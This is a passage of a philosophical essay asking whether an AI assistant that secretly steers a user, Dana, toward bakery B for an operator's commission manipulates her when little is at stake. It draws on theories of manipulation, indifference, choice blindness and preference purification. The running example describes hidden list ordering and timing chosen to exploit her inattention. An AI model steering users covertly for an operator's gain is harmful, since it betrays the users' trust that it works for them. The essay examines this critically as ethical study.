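# Steering people by advanced AI when little is at stake for them: volition, autonomy and manipulation

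## What does it mean to steer someone toward an outcome they hardly care about?

An AI assistant that plans a person's day influences what that person does, even if it gives no orders and tells no lies. It has to choose what to mention, in what order, and when. If it predicts the person well, it can make one outcome more likely than another through these choices alone. Most people would want limits on such influence when the stakes are high, but it is less clear what to think when the person hardly cares which outcome occurs.

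Suppose an assistant plans Dana's weekly trip to a bakery. If she thought about it, she would value a visit to bakery A at €10.00 and a visit to bakery B at €9.90. She never does, and left alone she goes to each half the time. Then the assistant starts listing B first and bringing up the trip late in the afternoon, when Dana tends to choose whichever option is listed first. She now goes to B 80% of the time. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, earns €1 for every visit to B.

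The change raises B's share of her visits from 0.5 to 0.8. A visit to A is worth €10.00 to her and a visit to B is worth €9.90, so she loses 0.3 × €0.10 = €0.03 per errand on average. The operator gains 0.3 × €1 = €0.30.

Many people will say the assistant did not wrong Dana, because three cents is less than the value of the time it would take to complain, both bakeries were open to her throughout, and she likes B nearly as much. Others will feel that she has a grievance that has little to do with the three cents. Even if she doesn't care which bakery she visits, she may care how her errands get decided, and she thought the assistant was working for her when, on this errand, it was working for someone else.

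The size of the loss can't by itself settle whether steering someone is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that if only harm made manipulation wrong, manipulating people for their own good could never be at all wrong, a view few if any philosophers defend. Some wrongs also seem to involve no harm. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined an intruder who opens a stranger's door without damaging the lock, naps in the bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, examines cases in which someone seems to violate another person's right against harm without harming them. These cases are hardest to reconcile with the theory that rights exist to protect their holder's well-being.

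This doesn't prove that Dana has a grievance. A sceptic can accept that the napper wrongs the owner, because owners may keep people out of their homes, but deny that anyone has a comparable claim over the order of a list. Both sides agree about the three cents, and disagree about whether Dana has any claim over how the assistant influences her.

### Steering and its neighbours

To steer someone is to act in a way that makes them more likely to end up with a particular outcome. The term is neutral, and covers both a friend who hides the cigarettes and a shop that puts chocolate by the till. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. Such an algorithm steers its users whether or not it has intentions, because steering doesn't require any.

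To call an outcome "more likely", we have to compare it with a baseline. In Dana's case, the baseline is the even split between the bakeries before the assistant changed anything. Baselines can be harder to find in other cases. Every list has some order, and if a user has only ever seen the assistant's lists, there may be no record of what she would have done without them.

Indirect steering works through a person's surroundings, information or options, without command, force or payment. The assistant could have steered Dana through any of these three, and the differences between them are clearest if we imagine it using each one.

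The assistant could simply tell Dana to go to B. A command is open, and she can refuse it or ask why. A threat is open too, but it attaches a penalty to refusing. Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which moves or confines the body, from coercion that usually works through threats and leaves the victim to act. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Which one a proposal is depends, again, on the baseline. Suppose the assistant agrees to plan the rest of Dana's week only if she goes to B. If it normally plans her week regardless, this is a threat. If the operator has for months withheld a planning service that Dana has paid for, the same proposal looks like an offer compared with what usually happens and like a threat compared with what the operator owes her. Kiener traces this ambiguity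 to Robert Nozick, whose example was a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a task.

Paying Dana to go to B would also differ from what the assistant did, because it would make B the better choice by her own standards. If the operator offered her €0.20, a visit there would be worth €10.10 to her. Some philosophers hold that an offer can coerce when the alternative is unbearable, but turning down €0.20 is far from unbearable. The assistant changed how often she makes each visit without changing what either is worth to her.

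Of the related concepts, rational persuasion is the hardest to distinguish from steering, because it also works through information. If the assistant truthfully tells Dana that B has a shorter queue today, and she minds queues, it has given her a reason she can weigh. Putting B at the top of a list gives her no reason to prefer it, unless she takes the order to reflect what suits her, in which case the order misleads her. Many cases fall between these two. An assistant could mention B's new rye loaf every week and never mention A's. Each remark would be true and relevant, but the assistant would be steering Dana by choosing what to mention.

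Is this kind of influence manipulation? The word usually covers objectionable influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but theories differ on which influence that is. Low stakes make the question harder. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something that the person "was not initially inclined to do", but Dana was already inclined to go to B half the time, so the assistant had no resistance to overcome.

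It is also unclear whether the assistant worked on Dana or on her situation. An example from Joel Rudinow, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The malingerer gave the officer a false belief but changed only the psychiatrist's circumstances. A reordered list partly resembles both cases, since it changes something outside Dana's head but works only because of how her attention behaves.

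### What Dana wants, and whose choice it was

People sometimes choose something other than what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, calls what a person wants their "volition" and explains the term with an example of two boxes. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and decides on that box. His volition is still for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A person's volition therefore includes what they would want on reflection.

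Yudkowsky says a helpful friend might advise Fred to switch, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Moving the diamond is indirect steering, and it serves Fred's volition perfectly, although he never finds out that he guessed wrong. So steering someone is separate from going against their volition. Dana's assistant does both, but it goes against her volition only slightly, because on reflection she prefers A by ten cents.

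Claims about what people "really" want are easy to abuse, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He measures how far a supposed volition is from the actual person by how hard it would be to explain to them. He thinks people helping a friend should stop at what the friend would readily agree to, because human guesses beyond that point are too unreliable and the urge to run other people's lives for their own good is too strong. Dana's preference for A easily meets this standard, since she would agree if she saw the figures. The claim that she really wants B, because the walk will make her a fitter and happier person, would take much more explaining.

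Autonomy concerns whether Dana runs her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. The entry distinguishes autonomy from freedom, the ability to act without constraint, which Dana still has because she can walk to A whenever she likes. A person can also lack autonomy in just one area of life. A smoker who can't stop, for example, may be autonomous in general but not about cigarettes. Nobody would say that Dana has lost control of her life because of a bakery list, but one can ask whether the motive that took her to B was her own.

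The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides autonomy into authenticity (values and motives that are one's own) and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Both depend on competence at understanding and planning. The report adds that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI. By this division, the assistant has not interfered with Dana's agency, but it may have affected her authenticity. She may be happy to take the first item on a list and get on with her day, in which case the motive is hers. But if she is happy to do so only because she assumes that nobody paid for the first place, the motive may not be fully her own.

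The stakes of a choice for a person are how much better or worse one outcome is for them than the other, as they judge it. Dana's stakes are ten cents, even if the owner of Bakery A might gain or lose far more from her choice.

### Four ways of not caring

We can infer very little about what a person is thinking from an even split between two bakeries. Dana could fail to care in at least four ways, and they don't all mean that little is at stake.

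She could be truly indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats indifference as a judgement that two things are equal in value, which is more than a lack of interest. If both visits were worth exactly €10.00 to her, she would lose nothing by being steered to B, and the operator would still collect its thirty cents. This case best supports the view that no one has grounds for complaint, at least if we leave out bakery A.

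In the example as it stands, she has a weak preference for A, meaning that a small inconvenience, such as having to cross the street twice, would outweigh it. (Logicians use "weak preference" to mean the relation "at least as good as".) Steering her toward B still goes against her preference.

Dana may also never have considered the matter. Say she has just moved to the neighbourhood and has tried neither bakery. Her preferences are then incomplete, and the encyclopedia entry notes that there may be only one way to fill such a gap, or several. Perhaps she can't stand caraway and B puts it in everything, so she would prefer the other bakery but doesn't know it yet. Or perhaps she would grow fond of whichever bakery she visited first. In that case, an assistant that sends her to B creates a preference without going against any she already has. If someone asks her a year later whether she minds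 having ended up at B, she will sincerely say that she prefers it, but her answer will be almost no evidence of whether the steering was all right.

Finally, she may be unable to compare the two. Bakery A belongs to an old friend who needs the business, bakery B hires people just out of prison, and she can't find a common scale for the two considerations. The entry's example is someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, though they may care enormously about both.

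A small discount helps to tell these conditions apart, provided that Dana stops to think about it. If she is indifferent between A and B, taking five cents off at B will lead her to choose B, because discounted B is better than plain B, which is exactly as good as A (B⁺ ≻ B and B ∼ A together imply B⁺ ≻ A). This assumes that preference and indifference chain together in the usual way, which some philosophers dispute. If she prefers A by ten cents, five cents off won't move her and twenty will. If she can't compare the friend with the former prisoners, neither discount will make the choice easier. And if she has never been to either shop, she needs to try the bread before anyone can learn much about her tastes from how she responds to a discount.

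This matters for an AI system that learns about people mostly by watching them, because all four Danas might go to each bakery half the time. If the system infers from the even split that Dana doesn't mind which bakery she goes to, it will be right about one of them and nearly right about another. For the other two, its conclusion will be a guess.

### Who gains

In the example, the operator gains ten times as much as Dana loses, a difference of €0.27 per errand. The world isn't necessarily better off by that amount, because the calculation leaves out the bakeries. Bakery A loses business, and if bakery B pays the euro as a commission, the operator's gain is a transfer from B.

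The same methods can also benefit the person being steered. If the assistant lists A first and Dana goes there 80% of the time, her average errand is worth €9.98, three cents more than when she is left alone. She still knows nothing about the ordering. Someone who objected to the original steer only because of her loss should therefore accept this one, but an objection to the secrecy still applies, at least in part.

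Third parties may gain as well. A city might want to shorten the Saturday queue at A, and an assistant could help by sending some people to B. Dana would lose her three cents, and strangers would wait less. Sometimes nobody gains. Suppose A and B are branches of one chain, no commission changes hands, and a quirk in the software puts B at the top. Dana still loses three cents. It would be odd to accuse anybody of exploiting her, though she could fairly ask why nobody had checked the software.

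Real cases will mix these. A company can correctly believe that a steer is good for its users and also earn a commission on it.

Dana's errand raises two questions. How much steering is acceptable when the person has so little at stake? And what could limit steering that people would not want, given that no one is likely to notice three cents?

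## If a person is indifferent, is there any will to override?

One answer to the question of how much steering is acceptable is that there is no limit when a person has nothing at stake, because steering her overrides nothing. Applied to Dana, the argument runs:

1. To override a person's will is to bring about one outcome when she would rather have had another.
2. A person who is indifferent between two outcomes would not rather have had either.
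3. Dana is indifferent between the bakeries.
4. So sending her to B does not override her will.

The conclusion follows from the premises. As the example stands, though, Dana isn't indifferent, because she would value A ten cents more if she thought about it. The difference is close to nothing, so the assistant overrides very little, but it still overrides something. To test the argument on a case where she is indifferent, suppose for now that a visit to either bakery is worth exactly €10.00 to her.

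### Picking without a reason

A person who is strictly indifferent between alternatives still has to take one. In their essay *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" and used "choosing" for decisions based on reasons. A shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans has a reason to take a can, because she wants soup, but no reason to take one can rather than another. Ullmann-Margalit thought that picking is pervasive, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose every time.

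Reasons can't settle a pick, because any reason to take one can is an equally good reason to take the next. A shopper who waited for a better reason would never take one, like the donkey in the old story that starves halfway between two equal bales of hay. Something else has to settle it, such as habit or which can is nearest. She could toss a coin, but she would still have to pick which can gets heads. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from tossing a coin and from acting on a hunch or a brute desire, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. To justify a choice, the shopper would have to say what was better about the can she took, but for a pick it seems enough that she had a reason to take some can and no reason to prefer another.

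This helps the assistant's defender, because Dana had no reason for going to A that the assistant has stopped her from acting on. Before the assistant changed the list, where she bought her bread depended on something other than a reason, perhaps which side of the street she was on, and now it depends on the order of the list.

However, the new cause is deliberate, whereas the old one was accidental. The assistant puts B first because the operator earns €1 when Dana goes there. She is still picking, but someone else has chosen, for a reason, what she will probably pick. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's argument with essentially shaping his career. He became a leading advocate of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that shift people's choices while leaving every option open and easy to take. If much of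 what people do in a supermarket is picking, whoever arranges the shelves can influence what they take home without going against any preference between the goods.

### Neither better nor equally good

The argument requires Dana to be indifferent, and the absence of a preference doesn't establish that. *Picking and Choosing* (in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, 1977) opens with a complaint about how decision theorists treat indifference. They start from a person's preferences, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and standardly add indifference to complete the ranking. They then usually give it no further thought. But if every gap counts as indifference, "indifferent" describes both people who find two things equally good and people who can't rank them at all.

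The five-cent discount that helped to tell the four Danas apart also separates these two groups, through what is known as the small-improvement argument. For the Dana torn between her old friend's bakery and the one that hires people just out of prison, the discount makes B better than it was, but not better than A. So A and B can't have been equally good to her, because then any improvement to B would have put it ahead.

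Philosophers disagree about what relation this leaves. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated the pattern as the mark of incommensurability, meaning that the two options' values can't be ranked against each other. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argued that such options can still be compared. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine that sculptor improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no single tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

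John Broome and others suspect that these cases involve only vagueness. There may be no fact about which bakery is better for Dana, much as there is no fact about which lost hair makes a man bald. Or perhaps one bakery is better by her own standards but she can't tell which, and five cents is too small to matter given her uncertainty. Whichever of these views is right, the third premise is doubtful, because her lack of a preference doesn't show that the two bakeries are equally good for her.

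If overriding a person's will requires acting against her preference, sending this Dana to B doesn't override hers, because she has none. Yet she may lose more here than in the original example, where the assistant acted against a preference worth ten cents. Raz thought that people shape their lives partly by deciding between options that reason leaves open. If Dana had stopped to think, she might have decided that loyalty to a friend matters more to her than giving strangers a second chance, or the reverse. The assistant's list makes it likely that she becomes a regular at B without ever having asked herself which matters more to her, so the assistant settles something she might well have wanted to settle herself. This counts against the argument's first premise, which measures interference with a person's will only by the preferences she already has.

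### Caring how the decision is made

Now go back to the Dana who finds the two bakeries exactly equal. She may still have views about how her errands get decided.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the classic account of desires about one's own desires, which he called second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When he gives in, he does something he wants to do, but he can truthfully say that a force other than his own will moved him. A willing addict has the same craving and would not want to be without it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move one to act, and he thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person. He called a creature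 that has none a "wanton".

Dana's case needs a slightly wider notion of higher-order preference than Frankfurt's, one that covers both her desires and how her decisions come about, including who influences them and for whose benefit. Such preferences are common. Someone who asks a friend to order the wine, and doesn't care whether it is red or white, can still object after learning that the restaurant pays the friend a share of the bill. Some people would object even without the payment, because they don't want any outside agent optimizing their lives.

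A higher-order preference can also make steering a net loss. Suppose Dana is exactly indifferent between A and B but would give up €0.40 per errand to keep commissions out of her list. She then loses more from the steering than the €0.30 that the operator gains.

Treating this as a preference between outcomes doesn't save the argument. The assistant's defender might say that going to B on a whim and going to B because of a commission are different outcomes, and that Dana prefers the whim. But then she was never indifferent between the outcomes on offer, so the third premise is false. If they count as the same outcome, she is indifferent, but her will includes more than her preferences between outcomes, so the first premise is false.

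All this assumes that she has such a preference. Many people have never thought about how their errands get decided, and some of them would happily let anyone else decide. About bakeries, Dana may be something like a wanton, who follows whichever inclination comes up and has no opinion about it. If that would still be true after she learned about the commission, the argument succeeds, because she has no desire at any level that opposes the steer. An assistant that has only seen her split her visits evenly can't know this.

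### Jam, tea and preferences nobody has asked about

The assistant could ask her. Her answer would be more informative if it reported a preference she already had than if she made one up on the spot. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports a relevant experiment at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden. Researchers posing as consultants surveying the quality of the shop's product range had 180 shoppers compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell.

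The experiment used trick jars, each with a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so that it could hold a different product at each end. After a shopper tried a sample, an experimenter closed the jar and quietly turned it over. The shopper then said which of the two products she preferred, tried it again and explained what she liked about it. Because the jars were upside down, she was sampling the one she had rejected. Each shopper did one trial with a swap and one without.

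By a generous count, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea. They commented on only 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps at the time. In the other cases counted as detected, the shopper either claimed at the end to have noticed, sometimes only after hearing about the trick, or remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter than before without realising that it was a different product. Shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and of the aniseed spirit Pernod.

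The shoppers missed swaps between products they found fairly easy to tell apart. They rated the ease of doing so at an average of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Those who had missed a swap gave much the same ratings as those who had faced none, and were about as confident in their choice. Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This made no difference to detection for jam, but for tea they detected only 19.6% of the swaps, against 46.3% among shoppers who expected no gift. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had.

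Hall and colleagues conclude from these results that we can't say a choice simply reveals an underlying preference. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend an outcome they rejected a minute earlier. So Dana might sincerely praise bakery B on her way home even if she had set out wanting A.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the shoppers had a preference when they first chose and then lost track of it. With jam, detected swaps tended to involve products that the shopper had rated further apart, as one would expect if the ratings reflected real likings, though this wasn't true of tea. The shoppers weren't asked to choose again, which would have helped to settle the question. Suppose everyone who missed a swap had compared the same two jams a week later. If most of them went back to their first choice, the preference was probably there all along. If they split evenly, the original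 choice was probably closer to a pick. If they now favoured the jam they had once rejected, the swap itself may have created a preference. Hall and colleagues mention their own later work, unpublished at the time, in which choice blindness changed what people preferred when they chose again.

They also admit that importance must matter at some point, since anyone would notice a stranger in place of their spouse at the altar. But *Haptic choice blindness* (2013) cites similar findings for moral decisions in an opinion poll, not just for groceries.

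A shopper who asks for grapefruit and gets cinnamon-apple doesn't get what she decided on, even if her preference was faint and she never notices. So someone can override a person's decision without her noticing. Dana's assistant, by contrast, influences her before she has decided.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

Many economists assume that a person who chooses inconsistently still has a consistent underlying preference, which she would act on if she reasoned well. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises the attempt to recover that preference, which it calls "preference purification", a term taken from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. This approach treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. For Sunstein and the economist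 Richard Thaler, that is what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

If purification works, Dana's assistant should list first whichever bakery the purified Dana prefers. The original example assumes there is such a preference, since the €10.00 and €9.90 are what the visits would be worth to her if she thought about it.

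Sometimes there clearly is a will to override. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell exactly the same product at different prices. A customer who buys from the more expensive one has made a mistake, because we can safely assume she would rather pay less. Most of their cases have no such standard for identifying a mistake. In one experiment they discuss, students put a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when deciding whether to sell one they already had, but $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money, although the possible outcomes were the same. This difference is hard to defend, but it is just as hard to say which figure is mistaken. In another experiment, workers ordering a free snack for the following week were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they ordered late in the afternoon, whatever time it would arrive. The time of ordering seems a bad reason to prefer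 a Mars bar to an apple next week, but we can't conclude from this that the apple was the right choice.

Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. They say that such customers' true preferences "do not formally exist" before the cafeteria's director arranges the counter. Since the director has to arrange it somehow, they think she should make the customers better off as judged by the customers themselves. But to do that, she needs to know what the customers would judge better however the counter was arranged. Infante and colleagues object that Sunstein and Thaler assume, without defending it, that such judgements exist.

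To show that it could be false, they imagine a man called Joe, who takes the cake or the fruit depending on which is more prominent, and his counterpart SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find that nothing he knows determines which is better overall. If he then follows his inclination and takes whichever is more prominent, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning. In that case Joe's habit isn't a mistake that better reasoning would correct. Infante and colleagues think purifiers overlook this possibility because they picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, a picture with no basis in psychology.

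Hausman replied that one can purify preferences without believing in any such agent. In his example, a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each binge as soon as it is over. It seems safe to say that she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their answer, *'On the Econ within'*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. Hausman's example is persuasive, but it depends on the woman's other attitudes, which all count against the binge. Dana doesn't regret going to B, and going there doesn't frustrate any settled aim of hers. When a preference is weak, the person will often have few other attitudes that could confirm it, so purification is likely to be least reliable when little is at stake.

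A more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues attribute to the economists Bernheim and Rangel, respects a preference only if it stays the same however the options are presented. It can also discard choices people made while their attention was impaired. Dana's late-afternoon choices follow the order of the list. If we discard them, the remaining choices split evenly between the two bakeries, so this method would give the assistant no ranking.

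If Dana has no preference, the assistant can't override one, and its defenders may welcome that. But it also undermines the claim that steering Dana serves her own good as she judges it, because she would have no preference to serve. The operator's euro would be the only reason left for putting B first.

### What a powerful system would do with a weak wish

Yudkowsky also starts from what people would want on reflection, but he plans for cases where reflection gives no clear answer. He defines humankind's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that these wishes agree. He proposed it as the initial aim of a very powerful AI, which would replace that aim if people's volition turned out to favour another.

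He names two things that make a wish hard to act on. "Spread" is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and no way to predict it better. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Spread, muddle and weakness all make a wish count for less, so a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

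As spread grows, or as a volition gets further from the person as they are now, the case for making something happen also weakens sooner than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but may not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake today. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the system should keep the options open and wait. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. He allows that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent.

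Higher-order preferences matter here too. "We may want things we don't want to want," Yudkowsky writes, and his system would check whether a person wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it. He imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky would leave the decision out of Fred's volition. Similarly, Dana might not want her habit of taking the first item on a list to count as evidence of what she wants. If so, her usually going to B when B comes first is no reason for the assistant to put it there.

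The assistant's defender treats Dana's indifference as permission to steer her. On Yudkowsky's approach, it would mean that her wishes give a system almost no reason to steer her in either direction. The comparison is loose, because his proposal concerns humankind as a whole, and ten cents to one shopper would be negligible in it. He suggested that people's volition should settle on a small set of rules that they can understand, rather than optimize every detail of individual lives. But he didn't make this part of the initial design, and in a late revision to the essay he decided that his rules for weighing weak and muddled wishes didn't belong there either. He now saw these rules as features that humanity might choose for its future, and worried that building them in from the start could make it too hard to agree on large changes.

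He did keep the rule that a system should never force an answer where there isn't one. That rule would be hard for Dana's assistant to follow, because it has to show her a list of bakeries this afternoon, and one of them has to come first.

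## When is influence manipulation, and do low stakes excuse it?

The assistant has to list one of the bakeries first, but that doesn't entitle the operator to choose the order that earns it a euro. The assistant's defender might argue that no order can be manipulative because some order is unavoidable. People defend nudges in the same way. A surgeon, for example, has to tell a patient how many people survive an operation or how many die, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The crowding doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival off the train.

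Philosophers dispute what manipulation is, and whether the assistant manipulated Dana depends on the definition. If it did, we also need to know what makes manipulation wrong to judge whether it matters when she lost only three cents.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, but this covers either too little or too much. The description best fits subliminal advertising as popular culture imagines it, where a message too brief to notice sends people out to buy a Coke. If manipulation has to bypass reason entirely, most of what we call manipulation doesn't qualify. The target of a guilt trip, for example, thinks about it, often at length. If any non-rational influence counts, a candidate who wears a suit to an interview manipulates the panel, since one day's clothes are almost no evidence of how she will work.

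More recent accounts hold that manipulation damages a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes AI manipulation as exploiting people's biases in ways likely to degrade the quality or integrity of their decisions.

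These ideas are hard to apply to Dana because she was barely deliberating. Before the assistant changed the list, she chose where to go on a whim, so there was little reasoning to bypass or effort to undermine. The timing looks worse than the order of the list, because by bringing up the trip late in the afternoon, the assistant avoids the hours when she might have thought about it.

Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and get a person's attention only when they are relevant, desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator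 considers its ideal setting. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, ruins Othello largely through insinuation, by getting him to treat things like a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of his wife's infidelity.

Noggle judged manipulation by the manipulator's own view of the ideal, partly to keep it parallel to lying, since someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. He also thought a rule against manipulation would be little use if people couldn't tell when they were breaking it. On his account, the same technique can be manipulative or innocent. For example, describing starving children in vivid detail is innocent if the speaker wants the listener to give the children's suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves.

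Noggle's account fits Dana's case more easily than the idea of bypassing reason does, because it covers attention. A bakery's place on the list is irrelevant to whether it suits her, so if someone at the operator wanted the order to sway her anyway, that person acted manipulatively, however small the loss. Noggle set aside cases in which someone changes the victim's circumstances instead of the victim, comparing these to herding cattle and manipulation proper to riding a horse. The list is more like riding, because it works through Dana's attention and she can still walk to A.

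The account is hard to apply when nobody has the relevant intention. Suppose the software tried both orders and kept the one that earned more, and nobody at the operator knew. Then nobody tried to lead Dana astray. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises this problem for trickery accounts in general. Such accounts work well when a person uses an AI system to manipulate others, but badly when the concern is the system's own behaviour, because most people think AI systems have no intentions.

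Some human manipulation doesn't involve trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He is manipulating her, but he needn't want her to believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate.

Cases like Mark's suggest that manipulation can be a kind of pressure, somewhere between persuasion and coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago manipulates without it, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

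The assistant did not pressure Dana, and it did not need to, because people with weak preferences offer very little resistance. If manipulation required pressure, it would almost never occur in choices like hers.

Two theories that try to cover both trickery and pressure lead to less certain verdicts. Joel Rudinow, who came up with the example of the malingerer in the psychiatric ward, thought manipulators either deceive people or play on some supposed weakness. Dana's habit of taking the first item when she is tired might count as a weakness. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or a choice against one's own better judgement. But Dana may not be making a mistake by taking the first item if working out which bakery she prefers would take more than ten cents' worth of her time.

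### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, her friends keep putting martinis in front of her until she gives in. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because she could see what her friends were doing and take it into account. In the other version, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. The information is true, and she makes a better decision by her own standards. Susser and colleagues still think these friends manipulated her, because they influenced her decision without her knowledge.

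Sunstein objected that it is hard to say what has to be out in the open, such as whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can act competently without knowing everything that influences them, if they can rely on certain assumptions. Smokers reasonably assume that health officials are trying to put them off smoking. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid the officials to move people from cigarettes to alcohol, the influence would have been hidden in the relevant sense.

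Dana assumes that the assistant orders her list for her benefit. The steer works only if she doesn't know that this is false, so it counts as manipulation on this account. It also exploits a weakness in how she decides and targets her in particular, which are the other two features that Susser and colleagues look for in manipulative practices.

The account is weakest on manipulation that hides nothing. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone is open about what he wants and how he is trying to get it, but many people would call him manipulative. Susser and colleagues consider similar cases, such as blatant guilt trips. They answer that if the target can't resist, she has been coerced, and if she can, she has acted on a bad reason. This is consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation. They also require someone to intend the hiding, so if the software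 found the profitable order by itself, they would have to say that nobody manipulated Dana.

Klenk thinks manipulators all fail to care whether their method of influence helps the other person to see her reasons. They choose whatever works, whereas a persuader chooses a method because it helps in this way. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must use a method that does in fact reveal reasons to the other person, and must be someone who would have chosen a different method if it hadn't.

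Klenk gives the example of a politician who wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. The voters respond correctly to sound arguments, so she hasn't tricked them into bad reasoning or put pressure on them. But she chose the arguments because they would win votes. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

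The drawback is that a great deal of influence counts as manipulation. The candidate in the suit again counts as manipulating the panel, because she didn't choose the suit to help them see reasons for hiring her. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other and that parents may often manipulate small children. He thinks influence either is or isn't manipulation, but that whether it is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion.

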